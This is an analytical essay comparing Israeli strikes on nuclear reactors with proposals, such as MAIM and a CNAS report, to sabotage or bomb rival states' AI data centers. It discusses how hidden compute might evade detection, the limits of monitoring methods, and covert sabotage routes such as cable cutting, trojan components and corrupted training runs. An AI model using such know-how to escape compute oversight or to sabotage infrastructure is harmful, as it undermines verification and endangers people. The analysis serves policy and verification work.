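Iran attacked the Gulf data centers because of what its enemies were already doing. Some American strategists have written about attacking a rival's AI program because of a system it has not yet finished, which is closer to the Osirak raid. In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which covers any two rivals. Jacob Stokes's August 2026 CNAS report deals with what the United States might do about China.

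### The theory behind MAIM

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI developers. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could use it to overpower its rivals, and that if the state lost control of it, those rivals would be in just as much danger. A rival therefore has reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or goes wrong, and must act before the system is finished, because afterward the rival may be too weak to act.

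Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals can act in time, since AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. Every government knows that others could sabotage its project, so each should expect a bid for sole control of AI to fail and should hesitate to make one. In their view, this deterrence already exists, whether or not governments have stated it.

The 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* describes how a state could escalate its sabotage of a rival's AI program. The state would begin with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centers only if those failed. Bombing would probably be unnecessary, according to the paper. In the worst case, a state might threaten targets unrelated to AI.

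The paper's main nuclear precedent is mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. It cites Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, as a precedent for covert sabotage. The comparison with the Cold War is loose because mutual assured destruction deterred the use of finished weapons, and each side could watch for missile launches. MAIM is closer to the Begin Doctrine, since it is supposed to deter a rival from building a system in the first place.

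From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union stole secrets from the American program and built its own bomb rather than attack the program. A government that fell behind in AI might well do the same.

Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, doubts the nuclear comparison altogether. She expects AGI to follow the path of earlier innovations that were not weapons in themselves, and to add to the existing security landscape. If she is right, a rival's lead would be more like an advantage that builds up over years than a bomb about to appear, which would weaken the case for attacking the rival's program early.

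### What CNAS proposed

Stokes worked on national security in the Obama administration and is now deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific security program. His report assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks how it would change the US-China rivalry. He divides the future into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. A preventive strike would most likely come when China was on the cusp.

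The exercise on stopping China is one of nine recommendations. Another calls for diplomatic channels on AI, including with China. A third is that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, an option with no real equivalent for a reactor.

Stokes wants the government to consider options ranging from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and physical strikes, including preventive ones. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." Stokes also wrote that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries, whereas cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation." The French technology site Developpez.com reports, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il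 est temps d'envisager*, that he calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war.

He has asked the government to plan for such strikes, which is very different from asking it to carry one out. Some coverage missed the difference. The headline of WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), from the German trade press, describes a crazy proposal for the United States to bomb China's AGI data centers.

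At an online event a week after the report appeared, Stokes said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. He compared this to the way policymakers once learned how nuclear weapons worked and used that science to work out policy.

This is the most useful part of his proposal, because neither Israeli strike followed a standard agreed in advance. Bush, too, decided what proof he needed about al-Kibar only after the evidence was in. If a government set the standard early, a leader would find it harder to lower or raise it to suit a decision already made.

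Researchers have already tried similar exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND's "Day After AGI" series, in which a simulated national security advisor leads the participants through a crisis. The CNAS exercise would focus more narrowly on when and how to intervene.

Several of Stokes's findings weaken the case for a strike. He argues that a state with AGI would not automatically dominate the world, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, military power and influence, and might fail. MAIM depends on nearly the opposite assumption. He also finds that AGI is moving up the Chinese government's list of priorities but does not guide the country's AI researchers the way it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. In September 2026 the United States was still some months ahead of China, and Stokes was preparing for a surprise breakthrough,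 for example in robotics. A CNAS (2025) commentary published the previous December was more cautious. It described military preemption as one extreme of the AGI debate and recommended humility, since nobody knows whether AGI is possible.

### How Chinese commentators answered

The sharpest reply came from Hu Xijin (2026), the retired editor of the nationalist newspaper Global Times, in a post on the news site ifeng on September 4. He wrote that China should treat an American strike on its data centers as a declaration of war and hit American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific, as well as targets in the United States. He suggested using an intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead, which he said would cost no more than a few hundred million yuan. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible. The Pentagon expects China to pass that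 number by 2030.

Hu presented himself as a private citizen and said that officials in neither country discuss such scenarios in public and that he did not want a war. He argued that Washington might risk a strike if it thought China would not answer in kind, so China had to make the idea unthinkable. This is ordinary deterrence, but his choice of weapon is alarming because American radar operators cannot tell whether an incoming missile carries a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and they would have well under an hour to guess.

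Other responses were angry but less specific. 华侨网 (2026), a Chinese-language news site in Canada, ran an article arguing that competition in technology is no reason for war. Its writer acknowledged that a think tank report is not government policy, but thought that discussing such strikes openly would poison the atmosphere. Kankan News (2026), a Shanghai outlet, interviewed Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai AI research institute, under a headline that attributed the proposal to American anxiety. According to WinFuture, Chinese state media likened using armed force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism.

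The Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒 points out in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026) that the two governments were then preparing their first formal talks on AI safety, planned for mid-September. It saw a contradiction between seeking such talks and discussing military intervention. Stokes recommends both, and a government can negotiate while planning what to do if talks fail. But Chinese officials will be less willing to describe their AI programs to the Americans if they suspect the information is wanted for choosing targets. Iran has given a similar reason for keeping inspectors away from its uranium.

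### What would set off an attack

An earlier proposal was clearer about what would trigger a strike. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, called for an international ban on large training runs and said that countries should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike," meaning one that broke the ban. The table compares his trigger with the others.

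| Source | What would trigger force | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Begin, 1981 | An enemy developing weapons of mass destruction | How far the program must have advanced |
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | A data center that breaks an international ban | The ban does not exist |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | An aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence | Which projects count as one |
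| CNAS, 2026 | None named; the exercise would look for one | The threshold and the evidence for it |
| Hu, 2026 | An American military attack on a Chinese data center | Whether China's government agrees |

Hu's trigger is the only one in the table that a government could recognize within minutes and without spies. The state that strikes first would therefore be acting on a disputed prediction, while its target would be responding to an attack that had already happened.

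CNAS recommends that the government track the inputs to AGI and set performance thresholds for the most advanced systems. Those thresholds might eventually serve as triggers for using force. But Stokes warns that AGI may emerge in a way that is "neither discrete nor observable." The usual definition of AGI contains no test, so two intelligence agencies could study the same model and disagree about whether it was AGI.

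Many writers suggest recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research and speeds up its own progress, as the line that should trigger an attack. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks this line is blurred too, because automation increases gradually. The leading state could also expand its data centers and training runs in steps so small that no single one would justify an attack.

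Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also answers this objection, arguing that a threat can deter without a precisely defined limit. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and it is more careful as a result. A state could also show its limits by starting with minor sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate.

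Vagueness about what would trigger a strike can help deter a rival, but it also leaves a president unsure whether to bomb. At Osirak and al-Kibar, the dates were uncertain by months, but everyone debating the strikes at least agreed that they were waiting for the reactor to start up.

Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with RAND, considers whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. A preventive strike would have to take place during that period, when a state may strongly fear a rival's progress but have little proof of it.

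### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Delaney breaks MAIM down into three claims and gives his rough odds for each. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though he notes the roles could be reversed.

The theory holds only if China expects that an American monopoly on superintelligence would end its status as a great power or bring down the Communist Party. Delaney gives this about a 70 percent chance. His main doubt is that even a superintelligence might not be able to disable every Chinese warhead, and a few dozen surviving warheads would probably still deter an attack. Influential people in China are also more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models lead to superintelligence, so China's leaders might not foresee the danger.

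China would then have to sabotage American AI badly enough to delay it by at least six months, and Delaney puts the chance of that at 60 percent. He thinks China could not believe any American promise to leave it alone, since nobody could enforce the promise once the United States had such an advantage. But China might fear retaliation or expect to catch up quickly, as the Soviet Union did in the 1940s. It might also consider bombing another country's civilian data centers too far outside normal conduct. Delaney replies that norms can change fast, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s.

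Finally, the United States would have to back down rather than risk a world war, which he also gives a 60 percent chance. American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and the two governments might agree to slow down together. But American leaders might think the threat was a bluff, because China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. They might also think that giving in would look weak.

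Each of these odds assumes that the earlier claims hold, so Delaney multiplies them and gets about 25 percent. The same figures give a chance of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17 percent, that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States refuses to back down. By his estimates, sabotage would lead to a confrontation between nuclear powers two times for every three times it led to American restraint. These are one analyst's guesses, and they cover every kind of sabotage. If China's only option were to bomb American data centers, it would probably attack less often, and the confrontations that followed would be more dangerous.

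William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, objects to the CNAS proposal on similar grounds. According to 愛傳媒, he warned that attacking Chinese data centers would risk a shooting war between two nuclear-armed countries, and called it "the height of recklessness" to strike them over how they might or might not be used in future. Stokes has also said that such a strike could lead to general war, but he and Hartung disagree about whether the government should prepare for a strike anyway. Planning does not commit the government to a strike, and it might persuade officials that none of the options is acceptable. It can also make a strike seem more normal, which is what the Chinese critics fear.

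RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a different way to prepare in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They advise the United States to prioritize avoiding a strategic disaster, make its AI industry more resilient, and develop defenses against enemy forces that use AI. They advise against either racing for AGI or trying to hold it back. The weakness of this approach is that it assumes a country can withstand whatever a rival's AI makes possible, which Hendrycks and colleagues deny.

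### Weak enemies then, nuclear powers now

Israel chose targets in Iraq and Syria, which could not do it unbearable harm in return. Neither country had nuclear weapons, while Israel is widely believed to have had them since the 1960s. The worst retaliation Israel had to fear was an attack with Syria's chemical warheads.

The United States and China are the likely targets of an attack on an AI program. The closest precedent is probably from 1963 and 1964, when American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program before its first bomb test. President Johnson decided against it. China had no nuclear weapons then, so attacking it was far less risky than it would be now.

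A nuclear arsenal does not deter every attack. Iraq in 1991 and Iran in 2025 fired missiles at Israel, which did not respond with nuclear weapons. But both attackers were already under heavy bombardment and had less to lose than a government at peace.

Whether bombing makes sense depends heavily on the target's strength. Suppose a government believes there is a 30 percent chance that a rival's AI will ruin it, and that bombing would cut this to 15 percent. If nuclear war would be equally ruinous, bombing makes sense only if it adds less than 15 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war. Against Iraq that added risk was close to zero, so Begin could act on weak evidence of what the reactor was for. A government considering bombing China or the United States would need strong evidence that the danger was real and that bombing would remove it for long enough to matter.

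Israel also differed from the saboteur in the MAIM theory because it was the stronger side, protecting its lead over neighbors that had no bomb. Under MAIM, the state that is behind attacks the one that is ahead. The CNAS scenario falls between the two, since the United States is ahead today but would consider force only if China were about to overtake it.

Commercial ownership makes it harder to direct a threat at whoever can stop the program. Saddam and Assad each controlled their own reactor and could have stopped building it. In the United States, private companies make many of the important decisions about AI, and a threat against Washington works only if Washington can restrain them. Delaney expects the government to take more control if China starts attacking. Until then, if a company doubled its computing power to serve more customers, Beijing might mistake this for part of a national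 bid for superintelligence. An attack would also harm those customers, as attacks in the Gulf did.

The Begin Doctrine has a poor record as a deterrent. Begin declared it just after Israel bombed Osirak, yet Iraq expanded its nuclear program and Syria later built al-Kibar. Assad evidently took the threat seriously, since he hid the reactor, but he built it anyway. Other governments may have quietly given up similar plans, so the doctrine's successes are harder to count than its failures. Still, if such a credible threat did not stop two weak states from trying, a less credible threat to strike data centers is unlikely to stop China or the United States.

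Supporters of MAIM can answer that the threat does not depend on bombing. States already carry out cyberattacks and covert sabotage against each other without going to war, so a threat to do more is easy to believe. This is the best defense of the theory, but it makes the Israeli raids much less relevant as precedents. The covert campaign against Osirak is a closer match. It slowed the reactor, but Israel still had to decide whether to bomb it. A government whose sabotage of a nuclear power's AI program did not do enough would face the same decision at far greater risk.

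Delaney thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. Bombing data centers would then be far more credible, but it would be part of an existing war, like the coalition's bombing of Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991, rather than a peacetime raid like those on Osirak in 1981 and al-Kibar in 2007.

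## Finding a program and judging its purpose: reactors and data centers compared

A government thinking of striking a rival's AI program would first have to determine whether the program exists, what it is for and how close it is to success. Osirak was public knowledge, while al-Kibar was hard to find. A large data center is usually easy to find, but it is much harder to learn what its chips are doing, and harder still to learn how far the work has progressed.

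### What shows from outside

The research organization Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centers. Its *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish one from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators beside the building, and an electrical substation. Scher and colleagues add in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that even public satellite images show the transmission lines of facilities with comparable power needs. The lack of power lines at al-Kibar was a clue to the reactor's purpose, whereas a data center's power lines help an analyst find the site but not judge its purpose.

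Analysts can also estimate a data center's size. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. By its own analysis, its estimates of the power available to the computers are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. By contrast, estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could make in a year differed by a factor of more than 20.

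It is harder to know where to look. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds satellite images poorly suited to discovering data centers from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. Epoch AI usually starts from a news report or a company announcement. After The New York Times mentioned Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch's analysts searched one county for freshly cleared land and recognized Amazon's style of building. A government that announces nothing and controls the press can deny outsiders this first clue.

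Images are better for checking a company's claims. In April 2025 the builders of a data center in Ajman, in the UAE, announced that its steel structures were complete. FAS examined an image from earlier that month and found that they had not even finished the foundations.

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. The database misses obscure sites, many sites under 100 megawatts, and perhaps some whose cooling equipment is hidden. Amazon's standard data center design has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

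Coverage of China is much thinner. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps Epoch AI's data, lists only three Chinese sites out of 86 and attributes this to the limits of open sources. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge*, from Strider, a company that sells intelligence on China, describes a planned national network of more than 250 AI data centers.

Analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's performance. Epoch AI's estimates for three Chinese sites, at Ulanqab, Horinger and Zhangbei, add up to about 236,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China can use about 2.8 million, of which about 1.8 million are inside the country. The three sites would account for about 13 percent of the capacity on Chinese soil. Intelligence agencies presumably know more, because they have better satellites and can intercept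 messages, but outsiders can't tell how much more.

Another way to find a program is to follow the chips, since only a few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten report in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Scher and colleagues argue that even a classified government program will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

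Smuggling weakens that argument. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows whether investigators detect a tenth of the smuggling or most of it. Investigators may also learn that chips went missing in Malaysia but not which Chinese building they ended up in.

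Some of a rival's program may be outside its territory. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have remote access to the equivalent of about a million H100 chips, many of them in Southeast Asia. It doubts that they could use this capacity for large-scale training, because signals take too long to travel. But the delay should matter little if all the chips working on a model are in the same foreign building. To stop that training by force, the attacker would have to bomb a third country.

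### Could a program hide by spreading out?

Developers normally train a model in one place because the chips must exchange updates constantly. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging updates with the others. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that this adds little to the computing needed unless the sites are numerous, short of memory and poorly connected. The exact increase for the largest models is unknown.

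Parshall considers a model whose training takes 10^27 arithmetic operations, the most that two of the treaties compared by Koopmanschap and Barten would allow. To finish within two years, a developer would need about 20,000 H100s, which would draw 32 megawatts including cooling. If the developer split the chips into groups of 16, the same run would need at least 1,250 sites. Each site would use about as much electricity as 20 American households and would look like an ordinary shop or office from orbit.

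Koopmanschap and Barten find that sites become much harder to recognize below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts. At that size, the cooling plant looks out of place on such a small building. At a tenth of the size, the coolers resemble those of a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter shipping container. They cite an image classifier that found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four smaller ones. If the owner is hiding the site, they think even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice.

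Parshall proposes searching the electricity grid. In British Columbia, a utility cut power theft by cannabis growers by more than 80 percent, partly by comparing the electricity it sent out with what its meters recorded. Each grower used about as much power as a 16-chip island. An island behind the meter of a large factory is harder to spot. Finding one might take about 30,000 inspections a year in the United States, roughly as many as the workplace safety agency carries out now.

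A government can check utility records at home and inspect the equipment behind a factory's electricity meter, and a treaty might let foreign inspectors do the same. A state planning an air strike might steal the records, but it could not send anyone to inspect the equipment.

For now, a state that hid its program this way would give up most of its computing power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger at 7 percent of the capacity of the largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That implies Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, so Parshall's hidden network of 20,000 would have less than 2 percent as many. A leading program is therefore unlikely to hide entirely in small sites, though it could do so more easily if better methods reduced the computing it needed.

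A state could also divide a training run among a few large sites. Satellite images would show every building, but not that the sites were all training the same model.

### The same chips do everything

American analysts inferred that al-Kibar was meant to produce plutonium partly by ruling out electricity generation and research. Analysts can rule out few uses for a data center, because the same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run scientific calculations.

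Even two sites that use about the same amount of power can have very different computing capacities. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 megawatts of power for computing and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* lists almost the same power, 169 megawatts, but only about 32,000 H100-equivalents. The figures differ because Epoch AI thinks the sites use different chips, mostly Huawei's own at Horinger and Nvidia's H20 at Zhangbei.

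The type of chip would also be a clue to purpose. ChinaTalk explains that the H20 is slow at arithmetic but moves data in and out of memory quickly, so it is much better at running finished models than at training new ones. But satellite images don't show which chips a building contains. Unless a company discloses the chip type, Epoch AI infers it from the owner's known purchases and the building's opening date.

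The Ulanqab campus in Inner Mongolia shows how public evidence can reveal more about a data center's construction than about its purpose. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* tracks the campus building by building, from land clearing in March 2024 to four working buildings and 221 megawatts in December 2025. Yet it lists both the owner and the user of the chips as "ByteDance (speculative)." The only direct evidence of purpose comes from VNET, the company that runs the campus, which has described it as oriented to large language models and handling training-related requests. This description is useful, but it is a company's account of its own business and does not describe any particular model.

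Electricity use might reveal more. During training, thousands of chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method for picking out that rhythm, which detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in simulated data, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy by measuring the power supply of a single chip.

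Both methods need equipment that a foreign attacker would struggle to install. The first requires a meter at the data center that takes at least two readings a second, and the second requires a probe beside the chip. Stolen electricity bills would not be a substitute, because most commercial smart meters in the United States record use only every 15 minutes or every hour, according to Parshall. Kimpson and colleagues stress that their method detects a regular schedule, which other kinds of work can also have.

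Even an attacker that knew for certain that a site was training a large model would not know whether the developer wanted a better shopping assistant or sole control of superintelligence. The same finished model might help with both advertising and weapons design, so its purpose depends on what the people who control it will do with it. They may not have decided yet, in which case espionage could not reveal their plans.

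### What a source inside could add

The photographs that the Mossad took in 2007 were convincing partly because a reactor's design limits what it can do. A photograph from inside a data center would show racks of computers and might establish which chips were there, but little else.

An intelligence agency could learn much more from documents and people. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as ways to gain confidence that no secret AI development is under way. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that agencies look first for the people and organizations most likely to run a covert project, as they have done with secret weapons programs, and watch for hiring and chip rentals. Baker and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements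 on AI* (2025) that whistleblowers could expose a program even if it were split among small sites, where satellites fail.

A stolen research plan could state a program's goal, unlike the al-Kibar photographs. But research plans change quickly, and a government that expected spies could plant a false one. The CIA checked the al-Kibar photographs against overhead images of the building. It could not check a file describing a model's abilities that way, unless its spies also stole the model weights and tested the model. The United States would then have the model too, and so would have less reason to strike the data center.

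The United States and China probably have unequal opportunities to spy on each other's AI projects. Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). It concluded that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American labs, according to The Washington Times (2025). TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* adds that China is the main or only maker of many critical data center parts, which could give its spies another way in. Gladstone's conclusion rests on interviews, and the company was arguing for tighter security. The conclusion also doesn't show how well American agencies can spy on Chinese labs.

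### No start-up date

The expected start-up of a reactor gave Israel a deadline in both 1981 and 2007. AI has several possible substitutes.

| Possible deadline | What an outsider might see | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| A data center starts operating | Finished roofs, cooling equipment, perhaps heat | The date applies to a building, and the building can serve many purposes |
| A training run starts | A change in power use, with a meter close by | Developers start many runs, most of them harmless |
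| A training run ends | Usually nothing until the developer releases the model | The developer may never release it |
| A model passes a capability test | Results for released models | The developer controls access to the others |
| AI takes over AI research | Reports from insiders | The change is gradual |

The opening of a data center is the easiest of these to see, but even that date is partly a guess. Epoch AI assumed that the buildings at Ulanqab began operating three months after workers finished the structure. Heat-detecting satellites might improve this estimate. FAS mentions one launched in March 2026 that can make out details about 3.5 meters across, but leaves the idea for future research.

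An attacker who learned that a dangerous training run had started would have little time to act. To find the longest run worth starting, Parshall adds together how fast chip performance per dollar (a), the efficiency of training methods (b) and spending (c) are each growing per year. The limit in years is one divided by that sum, or T = 1/(a + b + c). If a run takes longer than T, a competitor can start later with better chips and methods and still finish first.

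Parshall puts current progress at 1.37 times a year for chips and 3 times a year for methods. Even with no growth in spending, a sensible training run would last at most 1/(ln 1.37 + ln 3) years, or about eight and a half months, and less if spending were rising. Israel bombed al-Kibar six months after it got proof of the reactor, and it did not need to work out which of many reactors was the dangerous one.

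The end of a training run is the closest match to a reactor's start-up, because bombing the data center may then be too late to stop the model. It is also one of the easiest dates to hide. Baker and colleagues note that a developer breaking an agreement could use a model only internally, for example for AI research, which would delay any visible effect. Foreign analysts who judged progress by released products would then be testing an old model while the developer worked with a newer one.

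Better methods also let a developer make progress without building another data center. If efficiency triples each year, the same chips will be able to do a year from now what would take three times as many today. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3 times a year. An observer who counted only buildings and chips would therefore miss a source of growth almost as large as the growth in computing capacity.

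Epoch AI's estimate of computing capacity at Ulanqab stayed at 123,000 H100-equivalents from December 2025 to its update of October 30, 2026. If the users' methods improved at Parshall's rate, the same chips could do about 2.7 times as much useful training at the end of those 11 months as at the start.

Delaney doubts that a sudden leap in methods would surprise a rival, since AI progress has been fairly steady. But a government cannot infer how far a particular secret project has got from the pace of the whole field, and past estimates of rivals' progress have been unreliable. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that several Manhattan Project scientists came to think that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven much of the rush to build the atomic bomb. It also cites evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI.

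### Is AI easier to watch than a bomb program?

A large AI program is arguably easier to find than a secret reactor. According to Scher and Thiergart, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which is hard to conceal, although they note that reactors like those on aircraft carriers might supply that much covertly. Al-Kibar depended on a small circle of people who sent messages by motorcycle. A leading AI developer employs many people, who talk to colleagues and change jobs, and it usually wants customers and investors to know how well it is doing. Delaney expects that weak American security would let China follow technical progress inside American projects, and that even rapid AI self-improvement would begin slowly enough for China to notice.

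Outsiders could see far more with the rival's cooperation. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that inspectors could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips under a deal between the United States and China. If the world has about 20 million H100-equivalents, as ChinaTalk reports, the missing 1.5 percent would be 300,000, or 15 times what Parshall's two-year run requires. A state preparing to bomb its rival would not have those inspectors, so it would probably miss more.

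Most of these arguments are about whether a program exists and roughly how far it has advanced. They are probably right on both points, though this is less certain for China.

The same arguments are much weaker on purpose and timing. The openness about data centers is also partly voluntary. Companies publicize them because they do not expect anyone to bomb them, and a government that took the threat seriously could tell the companies to stop.

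### The 2008 confidence labels applied to a data center

The labels that American officials gave their al-Kibar conclusions could be applied to an imaginary campus, much like Ulanqab, in a rival state. The campus has four working buildings, with more under construction, and uses about 220 megawatts. The operator says it serves developers of language models, press reports link it to one large company, and the attacker has no source inside.

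| Conclusion about al-Kibar | Label | Equivalent for the campus | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High | The campus is a large AI data center | High |
| North Korea was helping to build it | Medium | The company named in the press is using it | Medium at best |
| The reactor was for a weapons program | Low | The campus is training a system meant to give the state sole control of superintelligence | Low |

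The first label is high because the cooling equipment, generators, substation and operator's statement are all consistent. The second depends on the quality of the press reports. Intercepted contracts or messages could raise it, but it would be low if the link were as speculative as ByteDance's link to Ulanqab. The third is low because nothing visible at the campus distinguishes a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary commercial project.

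The evidence behind the "low" label was stronger at al-Kibar, where the analysts had ruled out other uses, than at the campus. The same label can therefore cover both a probable threat and an improbable one, as some invented figures show. Suppose the al-Kibar analysts had started by giving a weapons program a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and the features they saw were 20 times as likely in a weapons reactor as in any other kind. The odds would then rise to 20 to 9, a probability of about 69 percent. At the campus, the visible features are about equally likely whatever the developer intends, so an initial 10 percent would stay at about 10 percent.

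Analysts would also have to judge timing at the campus, and their confidence in that judgment would be low as well. In 2007 the Americans could at least see that the outside of the reactor was finished. At the campus they might know when each building opened but not whether a dangerous run had begun or already ended.

A stolen plan describing the project's goal might raise confidence in the judgment of purpose to medium, if other sources supported it. For high confidence, an attacker would probably need evidence that the state's leaders had adopted that goal and that the chips at this particular campus were being used to pursue it.

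## Secrecy, damage and rebuilding: reactors and data centers compared

Israel kept silent about the 2007 raid for more than ten years, and the raid destroyed the one building essential to Syria's program. A government that bombed a rival's data center would have trouble repeating either success. Many people would notice the attack at once, and the developer would probably have other chips and copies of its work elsewhere.

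### Could a strike go unclaimed?

A strike on a commercial data center would be hard to hide, even if the attacker never claimed it. Israel's silence after bombing al-Kibar in 2007 helped because Syria wanted to hide the reactor and nobody else depended on it. A commercial data center can have thousands of customers, who would notice an outage within minutes. After the first drone strike in the UAE, Amazon's initial account of a power problem lasted only a few hours. A listed company would also have to explain the loss of a multibillion-dollar asset to its investors. Commercial satellite images would show the damage, and researchers already monitor many of the largest sites this way.

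The struck government would also have less to hide than Assad did. He built his reactor in breach of his treaty obligations, but no treaty forbids a state from training AI models on its own territory, so the government could present itself as the victim.

Silence is more plausible after a strike on a site used only for training, which might have no outside customers. A government that controls the press could blame an accidental fire. China's leaders might see some advantage in this, because admitting an American attack would bring demands for retaliation like Hu Xijin's. But the attacker would be guessing how a few leaders would react. In 2007 the Mossad guessed Syria's reaction correctly but the CIA did not, and a wrong guess about a nuclear power could do far more harm.

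An attacker's silence would hide little from Chinese or American leaders. Very few states could send aircraft or missiles deep into either country, and radar and satellites would probably show where the attack came from. Assad also knew that Israel had bombed al-Kibar, and Israel's silence only spared him from having to say so publicly.

### Sabotage that might pass for a fault

Covert sabotage is easier to deny than an open strike. Delaney suggests that China could pay criminals inside the United States to cut a site's internet cables, sabotage its power supply or set off explosives there. The 1979 bombing of the Osirak reactor core near Toulon is a precedent. An unknown group claimed responsibility for it.

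According to TIME, the consultancy Gladstone AI describes an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. The published version of its report omits the method, so outsiders cannot check the figures. Officials and data center operators also told Gladstone's researchers about an attempt to sabotage one component at a site like those of the top American companies. If it had succeeded, it would have shut the whole site for months. The public knows about the attempt only through these interviews, so other sabotage may have stayed secret.

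A saboteur could also tamper with equipment before it arrives. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that Chinese components could carry "trojan horses" into American data centers. If such a component failed, engineers might think it was merely defective.

Tampering with the training itself is harder to hide. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice and return to the last good checkpoint, according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Berkeley nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI development. The damage depends mostly on how long the tampering goes unnoticed. If a saboteur corrupted a run on day 45 and engineers discovered it on day 60, they would lose about 15 days of work, plus the time spent finding the cause.

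MIRI is also skeptical of malware that destroys hardware. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips come in several makes and belong to different organizations, and their operators could limit the damage by switching off the power.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), who support MAIM, argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the risk of sabotage deters a developer whether or not anyone can trace it. But they also want early, limited attacks to tell a rival that it has crossed a line. An attack cannot easily serve as a warning and remain untraceable. If the developer blames a faulty transformer, it will replace the transformer and carry on, but if it recognizes the warning, it will have a good idea who sent it. The saboteur could admit responsibility in private, much as Olmert reportedly did with Assad through Turkey, but it would then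 have no deniability with the government most likely to retaliate.

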